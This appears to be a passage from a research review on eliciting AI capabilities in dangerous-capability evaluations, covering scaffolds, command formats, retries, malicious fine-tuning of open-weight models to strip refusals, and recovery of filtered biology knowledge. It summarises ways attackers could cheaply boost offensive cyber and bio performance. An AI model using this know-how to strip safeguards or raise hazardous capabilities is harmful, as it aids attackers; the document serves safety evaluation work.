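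A new scaffold can raise a model's score by presenting the task, or accepting the model's commands, in a format that suits the model better. It can also raise the score by allowing more attempts, better tools or more computing time, which would help even a model that was completely fluent in the original format. Only a gain from the better format supports the claim that rare formats lead to underestimates of capability, and most studies change several of these things at once.

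### How much METR could add to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR reported testing a series of agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, building a small web service and answering difficult questions using a browser. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task. METR chose this budget to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and the agents' scores had stopped rising by that point.

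| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 base model | Basic, with a worked example in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | All tools, plus a reward model | 38% ± 6 |

The basic scaffold let the model run Python programs and commands. The most elaborate one added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At each step, it also generated eight possible actions and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR trained this reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

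OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turned the base model into a product, added about 26 percentage points, similar to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work on the scaffold added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent.

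A gain that isn't statistically significant could still be fairly large. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference would run from just below zero to about 16 points, and a 16-point gain would be more than half the original score.

Format probably matters most in the jump from 5% to 30%. The base model had to write its actions in a notation it knew only from the prompt, and METR spent just a day or two on that prompt. METR thought more work would probably improve the base model's score and shrink the gap. This is more plausible because notation had a large effect on the base models that Qin and colleagues tested. But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and pursue a goal over many steps, and METR's figures don't show how much of the jump came from those skills rather than from fluency in the format.

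METR also found that a scaffold can easily make performance worse. It tried two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result. The LangChain version did worse even after METR fixed how it handled long outputs and slow commands. Without those fixes, it performed very poorly.

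These results may not apply to hazardous work. Cybersecurity tasks made up only 2% of the total weight, while question answering and reasoning made up about 60%. METR warned that dangerous tasks might be less similar to the tasks OpenAI had already optimised GPT-4 for, leaving more room for easy improvements. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and did not try training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. On the other hand, METR chose tasks of a difficulty likely to reveal differences between these agents, so a broader set might have shown smaller gaps.

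### Formatting faults in tests of o1

Later in 2024, METR tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities, because a small amount of work on the scaffold had brought substantial gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. This new type of model was evidently easier to improve than GPT-4 had been.

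US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, tested an early version of o1 before its release and found that it made errors in calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran the tests on a separate development set of tasks, read the results by hand, and adjusted the prompts and environments. They then ran the full set, found that some faults remained, returned to the development tasks to reduce them, and ran the full set again. They also added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors.

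With these repairs, o1 solved 45% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, in at least one of ten attempts. The best comparison model solved 35%. o1's average score on a single attempt was also 35%, so the extra attempts added ten points. o1 compared less well with the other models on the British institute's own tasks. At the easiest level, which the institute called "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% in ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 90%.

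The institutes said that a version of o1 better optimised for using tools might score higher on many of the tests. The 79% could reflect leftover formatting faults, or o1 could have been worse at those tasks. The scores alone don't distinguish these explanations, and neither do the error bars, which leave out the effect of changing the agent's design.

This is direct evidence that format can interfere with a dangerous capability evaluation. The evaluators noticed the problem and fixed it, but they had limited time and expected users to discover further techniques after the release.

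### Rising scores on the same hacking challenges

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking challenges from a high-school competition. In each, the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in the original 2023 paper. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks. A more elaborate scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72 out of 100 that September. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported 81 out of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, using what they describe as plain agent design. The totals differ because some teams excluded tasks that agents had no way to solve.

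Turtayev and colleagues argue that the earlier studies had not drawn out the models' full abilities. The sequence of scores is weak evidence for this, because the models changed along with the scaffolds. We can't infer from a later agent's 95% what Gemini 1.0 would have scored with a better scaffold.

Their results for GPT-4o are much better evidence. With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks (31%) in a single attempt and 43 when given ten attempts. With the improved scaffold and GPT-4o in every role, it solved 79 (93%) in up to five attempts. Extra attempts can't explain most of this gain, since GPT-4o solved 36 more tasks with the new scaffold than it did with the old one and twice as many attempts.

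Turtayev and colleagues started from their best agent, which used o1-preview to plan and GPT-4o for everything else, and undid one change at a time to see which ones mattered.

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |
| Original command format | 73 |
| 10 turns per attempt instead of 30 | 77 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
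| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |

The improved agent used structured output, an OpenAI feature that makes the model's reply fit a specified layout. According to Turtayev and colleagues, this helped GPT-4o write valid commands and submit flags in the correct form. With the original format, the agent solved eight fewer tasks. That drop was larger than for any other change to the scaffold and almost as large as the drop from switching to a smaller model.

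That loss of about nine percentage points may understate the effect of format, because the agent had five attempts at each task. Suppose, for illustration, that formatting errors cut an agent's chance of success from 60% to 30% per attempt. With one attempt, the errors lower its score by 30 points. With five independent attempts, they lower it from 99% to 83%, a difference of 16 points, and with ten attempts the difference is less than 3 points. An evaluator who allows many attempts will therefore see a smaller effect of format, as long as the model sometimes gets the format right.

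The losses in the table also add up to much less than the total improvement. One change can partly make up for the absence of another, and the table omits the change that Turtayev and colleagues considered most important, having the model write down a thought before each action. This changes the layout of the model's output and also gives the model room to reason, so it isn't purely a change in format or in computing time.

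Some of the 95% may come from memory. The agents occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, so Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's models were trained on part of the benchmark. Memorised answers would have helped GPT-4o with the old scaffold too, so they are unlikely to explain most of its improvement.

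Other hacking tests have produced similar jumps. Turtayev and colleagues cite Project Naptime, in which Google's Project Zero security team redesigned the agent for a set of tests that Meta had published. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one category of problems and from 24% to 76% on another.

### Changing only the notation for commands

Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of format more directly in their *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*. They wrote 15 new hacking challenges, so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. They varied whether models had to write their commands in XML, Markdown or JSON, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of this notation from differences between challenges.

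GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model also varied markedly, usually doing best with XML. Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 72B performed more consistently. Anurin and colleagues found no straightforward reason why only some models were sensitive to the notation.

JSON was also the worst notation for the base models that Qin and colleagues tested, but GPT-4o had been through OpenAI's full post-training. An awkward notation can therefore hide hacking skills even in a fully post-trained model, and rewriting a few lines of the scaffold may be enough to reveal them. As with the base models, though, this is only weak evidence about the effect of rarity, and the experiment doesn't show how much more a really obscure notation would have reduced performance.

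Anurin and colleagues count a model as able to complete a challenge if it succeeds even once in any configuration they tried, reasoning that an attacker with large computing resources could probably design a better configuration. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model can do the task at all, but it can mislead readers about how often the model succeeds.

If an evaluator tries several formats and reports the best success rate, luck will push that rate up. For example, suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time in each of three formats, so format makes no difference. If the evaluator runs each format ten times, the best of the three will still score about 31% on average. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the format on one set of runs and measure the score on another. The 24.7-point difference for GPT-4o is too large and too well supported statistically to be the result of this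 kind of luck.

The benchmark also shows why evaluators have to examine failures before blaming the format. OpenAI's o1 models did badly on it, and Anurin and colleagues attribute this to safety filters that obscured what the models could do, which changing the notation would not necessarily have fixed.

### What $36 of computing can buy

None of these studies set out to measure what a particular attacker could afford. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave their imagined attacker a budget of eight hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and could not use a stronger model or outside expertise. They studied five ways to improve the agent:

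- make repeated attempts at the same task
- allow more rounds of commands and results within an attempt
- have the model read its last failed attempt and add advice to the prompt for the next one
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks
- have the model propose new workflows for the scaffold, and test them on practice tasks

Wei and colleagues tested the agent on 36 of the InterCode challenges and kept 54 others for practice. The original agent solved 58% on average in a single attempt. With the best use of the budget, performance rose by more than 40%. This gain is relative, so the score rose by at least 23 percentage points, to about 81% or higher, which is roughly eight more of the 36 challenges.

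Much of that gain probably comes from retries rather than format. The baseline is the score for one attempt, while an attacker who can start again gets credit for a success in any of several attempts. If every challenge were equally hard for the agent and its attempts were independent, one extra attempt would raise the score from 58% to 82%. Real challenges vary, and the agent fails some almost every time, so it needs more than one extra attempt. Even so, anyone quoting the 40% figure should say that it includes retries.

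Wei and colleagues point out that only some targets allow retries. An attacker who has a copy of a program can try to break it as many times as they like. A login page that locks the account after a few failures may allow only one serious attempt, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Fine-tuning and searching for better workflows can help, but they take a lot of compute because the attacker must collect practice tasks and test each new version. An attacker with a small compute budget can therefore do much less against a target that limits retries.

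When retries were possible, adding advice to the prompt worked better than repeating the attempt and needed only one extra model call each time. An evaluator who estimates risk by running the same prompt many times could miss this gain. The improved prompt might clarify the format, but it might equally steer the agent away from an approach that had already failed, which is closer to search.

The fine-tuning experiment comes closest to testing the fix proposed in the claim about rare formats. The model went through the 54 practice challenges once, and Wei and colleagues trained it on its 33 successful attempts. After five passes through these examples, it did better than the original model on the test challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. Since the model had written all the examples itself, the training can't have supplied hacking knowledge from outside. It presumably made good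 habits more reliable, which could include using the tools and command format correctly. Ten passes raised the single-attempt score on the practice challenges further but made the attempts less varied, so the model gained less from having many of them.

The $36 covers only computing. Someone also has to write the programs that revise prompts and train the model, but Wei and colleagues have published their code, which others can reuse.

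### Scaffold effects in newer models

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and better models might depend less on their scaffolds. Starace (2026) tested this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, with hypotheses registered in advance. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, three times each, with three scaffolds.

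The first scaffold was ReAct. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. The third wrote a complete plan and then started afresh to carry it out. These are the scores on the harder questions, leaving out attempts that ended in a technical error:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
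| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The choice of scaffold changes which model looks stronger. Opus 4.7 scored 20 points below GPT-5.5 with ReAct, but 7 points above it with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold, but on these questions Opus 4.7 was the most sensitive of the three Claude models. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points.

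Starace reports that the gap for Opus 4.7 is 28 points when attempts affected by a software fault are excluded, and 14 points when they are counted as failures. The fault occurred when web addresses from earlier in a run had dropped out of the model's context. This is more likely in long runs, which are probably more common on difficult questions. Excluding the affected attempts may therefore have made the two planning scaffolds look better than they were, in which case the true gap would be between 14 and 28 points.

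The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct agents had a web browser that kept its state between actions, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace notes that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of tools and scaffold structure. Comparing the two planning scaffolds with each other avoids this problem. Opus 4.7's scores on them differ by only 2.5 points, so the different tools could account for much of its 28-point gap with ReAct. The scores differ by more than 27 points for Haiku 4.5 and about 11 for Gemini, so structure alone matters for some models.

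More computing time doesn't explain the results. On the harder questions, the ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 and 6 for the others, and wrote more text. Answer format may explain a little, because the official grading program marked the answers, rather than a person or another model. The prompts for both planning scaffolds required the model to return only the answer in the requested form, and the rater checked that it had.

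Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A separate planning step might add less to a model that already plans at length before it acts, so the gaps could be smaller for models in their normal configuration.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such advantage for a specialised scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offer for their own models. In tests with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither outperformed METR's default scaffolds, a simple ReAct loop and a more complicated design called Triframe.

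This is some evidence against a large hidden effect of format in current agents. A developer has good reason to train its model for its own product, so Claude Code and Codex are probably close to the formats these models know best. If unfamiliar notation in METR's scaffolds had been lowering the models' performance much, the models should have done better in those products.

METR's estimates of a model's time horizon are imprecise. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with 50% success. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) reports an estimate of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks should be more precise, because both face the same hard problems, but it could still miss a modest improvement.

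Ready-made agents also reduce the effort an attacker needs, because a novice no longer has to build a scaffold to benefit from one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours to solve hacking challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. The harder challenges were very difficult for novices and for people with some technical background. RAND reports that people without expertise can now solve all of them with coding agents, which anyone who can install Claude Code can use. The models also improved over the same period, so the change can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

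### Why some gaps are large and others small

The gain from a better scaffold depends heavily on how good the evaluator's first one was. The original InterCode scaffold allowed ten actions, cut each result off after 500 characters and showed the agent only its last five steps. GPT-4o often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Removing those limits was bound to help, whatever the task format. METR's basic scaffold was simple but had no comparable limits, and METR found a much smaller gain. If METR had started from AutoGPT, it would have reported a larger elicitation gap for the same model and the same final agent.

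Scaffolds can also differ in both their tools and the format they require, so comparing their scores may not show which difference affected performance. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyse scores from benchmark-specific and general-purpose scaffolds. One of the general-purpose scaffolds requires the model to write Python code for every action, even to search the internet. If a model does worse with it, the reason could be the search tool or the need to write each search as code.

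The developer's own training also matters. OpenAI's post-training had already given GPT-4 most of the gain that METR measured, which left less for others to add. The early version of o1 still had trouble with basic tool calls. Evaluators who test models before release are more likely to receive such unfinished versions, and they have less time to work around the faults than users will have later. This underestimate may disappear once the developer finishes training the model, but the score that informed the release decision would still have been too low.

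Small formatting faults also add up over a long task, as illegal moves do over a chess game. If a single fault ends the attempt, raising the share of correctly formatted commands from 97% to 99% increases the share of fault-free attempts by 9 percentage points on tasks that take five commands and by 39 points on tasks that take 50. Evaluators who test only short tasks could therefore conclude that a scaffold hardly matters, when it matters a great deal for the long operations that worry them most. The gain would be smaller if the scaffold let the agent see its mistake and try again.

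None of these agent tests used a format that was rare in the sense of the original claim. Any programmer would recognize the notations in 3CB and the command lines in InterCode. The nearest case is the earlier experiment in which GPT-5.4 used Python to generate programs in obscure languages. An evaluation that gives a strong agent an interpreter and time to experiment may therefore already include the fix an attacker would make, though a weaker agent may need someone to supply it.

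## Fine-tuning a model to estimate the worst case

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can build a better scaffold around it and also train it further. Before release, a developer can estimate what such an attacker could achieve by training a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in a hazardous field, then testing that copy. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model.

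### How OpenAI played the attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker would use a modified version.

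OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of extra training on it. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its own most effective training methods. The attacker in the earlier hacking study was far weaker, with a budget of $36.

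OpenAI tested the model in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the other severe risk it tracks, because it judged the model far from a dangerous level there and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model did as well as before on a general science benchmark. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities in each field. For biology, the model practised answering questions with a web browser. Some exercises involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because the model had lagged furthest behind experts on that task in early runs. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking challenges with a command line and a browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

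They compared the results with OpenAI o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the tuned biology model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

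### What the training changed

The table combines results from the study with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The expert scores are not all of the same kind. For example, 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers, and 36.4% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

| Test | Form of the answer | Expert score | Result after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
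| Long-form questions about biological threats | Long text, graded against a rubric | About 20% | Rose from 0% to above the expert score |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% | One point above o3, below the experts |
| ProtocolQA | Short text | 54% | Below o3 and the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short text | 36.4% | Below o3 and the experts |
| Professional hacking challenges | Commands in a terminal | None | Slight gain, within the margin of error; below o3 |
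| Attacks on simulated networks | Commands in a terminal | None | 0% before and after, without hints |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. The model card reports results for the release version of gpt-oss instead of a near-final one, and there o3 scores higher on that test too.

The tuned model did about as well as the three other open-weight models on the long-form questions and about as well as Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice test. It was slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. It clearly beat all three on TroubleshootingBench, but so did gpt-oss before the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average across these, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

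Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They did not fine-tune the competing models, so those models' worst cases are probably worse than their scores suggest, and the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds.

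In cybersecurity, the researchers also tried training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible commands at each step. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Retries helped more. To estimate how many an attacker would need, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

This is the pass@k formula for independent attempts with an added α, which accounts for the model failing repeatedly for the same reason. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Needing that many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

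The zeros on simulated networks are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI ran 30 trials per evaluation, and 30 failures are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 9.5% per attempt. A model with that rate would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts. The model's failure in all five networks makes such a high rate less plausible overall, but the rate could still be that high in one of them.

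### Whether the training fixed a format problem

The clearest gain was on the long-form biology questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser. A rare format doesn't explain the gain, since chat models routinely write long answers.

Training helped least in cybersecurity, where some of the failures look like format problems. The model had trouble parsing text when it used its tools, and it misunderstood the time limits on commands. Training on hundreds of challenges in the same kind of environment barely raised the score, though one might have expected it to fix such faults. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, which left less to gain. METR's tests of GPT-4 suggested something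 similar.

The study can't show how much of any gain came from format, because its tests differ in subject as well as answer format, and the training changed the model's refusals, browsing and knowledge together. ProtocolQA offers a way to separate these effects, since OpenAI made its version by turning 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones. OpenAI could have run both versions before and after training to check whether training closed a gap between the formats on the same material, after allowing for lucky guesses. Three of SecureBio's four tests ask the model to select every correct option, which is probably a less familiar format than choosing one, but Wallace and colleagues discuss those results mainly as an average across all four.

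OpenAI did have the advantage of knowing the model's own chat format. During training, gpt-oss learned a custom format called harmony, which uses special markers to separate its reasoning, tool calls and final answers. OpenAI says that using harmony properly is critical to getting the model's best performance. Its own researchers were unlikely to get this wrong, but an outside evaluator who used a generic chat format could underestimate the model. Attackers can avoid the same mistake by following OpenAI's published guide.

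### Restoring knowledge that developers left out

A worst-case test should also cover skills that an attacker could teach the model. Some developers try to prevent dangerous skills by filtering hazardous material out of the original training data. If the filter works, the model lacks the knowledge rather than just failing to show it. Fine-tuning such a model is therefore a good test of how much harder it is to teach a model a new skill than to bring out one it already has.

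O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it resisted less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

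Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly brought back the suppressed knowledge but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The text contained no relevant biology, so the recovered knowledge must have been latent.

O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, which can be a misleading measure of what fine-tuning has done. On the standard version of their main test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even so, training filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores. The researchers suspect the models had learned to exploit clues in the questions. A higher score after fine-tuning may therefore come from such clues rather than from a latent or newly taught skill.

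Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data without medical content and compared them with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

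At the largest size, the model trained without individual medical words and phrases needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text, but its loss fell almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. Excess description length is meant to capture this difference.

The size of the difference depended on the filter. A model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, probably because scattered medical passages remained in its training data. An evaluator can't assume that a skill is absent just because the developer filtered the data.

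Other studies have tested models that learn from proteins or DNA instead of human language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with and without data on viruses, so they knew how well each filtered model would have done without the filter. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. This used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion in the original training.

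Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. It took three to six times as much computing as a model with 650 million parameters, so the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude the cost of finding suitable data, which is mostly public for proteins but may not be in other fields. The tests measure how well models predict properties of viral proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

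After Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, it did better on viral ones too, even though the training included none of the missing data. The training closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

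Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a clearer case of a model retaining knowledge despite data filtering. They tested Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. They scored how well its predictions about mutations in human viruses matched laboratory results, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Fine-tuning equivalent to about 29 hours on one H100 processor raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model.

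But they got nearly the same score, 0.159, without changing Evo 2, by fitting a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the model's internal representations. The usual way of reading Evo 2's predictions had apparently missed information that the model already contained. This resembles a format problem, since only the way of getting an answer out of the model changed.

The probe was trained on 5,600 labelled examples, so Evo 2's score of 0.159 does not come entirely from knowledge already in the model. As a check, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to a Llama language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's score was 53% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. The difference between the scores is better evidence of latent knowledge in Evo 2 than its full score. Wei and colleagues consider all of these scores modest and say that Evo 2's current abilities are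 not easy to exploit.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2, but recovered less. On a prediction task about a virus the model had never seen, it scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5 and a specialised tool scores 0.8. A version fine-tuned on viruses that infect only bacteria stayed at chance, so the gain depended on the content of the training data, not just on more training on DNA sequences. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability fine-tuning recovered.

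Teaching a missing skill takes more training than bringing out a latent one, but the computing can still be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle. They say the collection of datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely hazardous data might be harder to produce.

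An attacker may also be able to supply the information in the prompt instead of through training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. OpenAI's biology test included a search tool, but a fine-tuning test without one could miss part of what a filtered model can help with.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some general biology data. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. That is reasonable for general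 biology, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the hazardous text that OpenAI removed entirely. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding such documents back might improve the model further.

### How well the result bounds an attacker

The best argument for OpenAI's method is that the company is much more capable than most of the people it is worried about, with more money, better training methods and detailed knowledge of how it built the model. The method therefore meets the standard of human-bounding elicitation for lone criminals and small groups, though perhaps not for a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

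Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's work. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked very urgent. OpenAI declined a recommendation to use better scaffolds in all the evaluations. It had tried this in some of them and expected limited further gains.

That decision matters because a scaffold can sometimes do what fine-tuning can't, as Chapman's chess results suggest. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets that covered some skills well and others not at all. OpenAI says its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, since better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. The study is good evidence of what one strong team could do with its chosen methods, but it doesn't establish the most that anyone could do.

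A task format that lowered the scores of both gpt-oss and its competitors would affect OpenAI's two conclusions differently. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 30% on a test and a competing open-weight model scores 28%, but a better format would raise the scores to 60% and 58%. OpenAI would be right to conclude from the original scores that gpt-oss adds little to what attackers can already download. But if the danger threshold were 50%, it would be wrong to conclude that both models were safe.

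Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each new model is compared only with its competitors, a series of small improvements could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter much. They therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

The developer's advantage may also shrink after release. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that attackers need less and less expertise because AI agents can do the engineering for them. The main obstacle would then be cost. If so, comparing OpenAI's team with likely attackers becomes less reassuring each year, even if nobody discovers a new training method.

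However, an old model matters less once attackers can download a better one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If newer open-weight models keep appearing, an attacker who waits for better fine-tuning methods will probably apply them to a newer model. The developer's estimate therefore needs to remain accurate mainly while its model is among the best available.

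The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. It goes further than OpenAI's test by also recommending that developers consider a range of modified versions, including models that attackers have edited directly or merged with others. These recommendations don't establish that the developers of 2026's open-weight models have repeated OpenAI's test. Even if they have, the reliability of their results would depend on how well they elicited the models' capabilities. A developer with less skill or a smaller budget would probably get a lower score from the same model, and could mistake it for evidence that the model is safer.

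## Whether hazardous tasks come in rare formats

The largest format effects so far came from obscure programming languages and unusual chess notations. The claim about underestimation matters only if hazardous tasks, or the tests that stand in for them, come in formats that models handle about as badly. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a format appears in it. But they can compare scores on hazard tests in different formats and ask whether each low score is due to the format or to a lack of skill.

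### Exam questions and written answers

Many tests of hazardous biological knowledge are exams. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Two sets are multiple-choice questions with one right answer, three require selecting every correct statement in a list, one requires short answers, and two are longer projects that involve code and other tools.

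The raw scores don't show which format models handle better. Models working alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where one option is right, and 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where they had to find every correct statement. But random guessing would get a question with seven statements right less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% when one option out of four is right. Even a model that judges each of seven statements correctly 90% of the time will get the whole question right only 48% of the time. Experts scored 32.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, so strict marking could explain the models' result even if the unfamiliar format had no effect.

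Evaluators can check for this by giving partial credit. Zhang and colleagues scored their human participants this way, counting how many statements each person would have to add or remove to reach the right set. If a model's answers are usually one statement away from correct, its score understates its knowledge.

A model has also outperformed most experts under strict marking. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, also asks test-takers to identify every correct statement. Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which the leading model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists.

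Chat models have little trouble with open-ended questions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the dates when models first did better than people with PhDs on its private tests:

| Test | Expert score | First model above the experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Open-ended chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |
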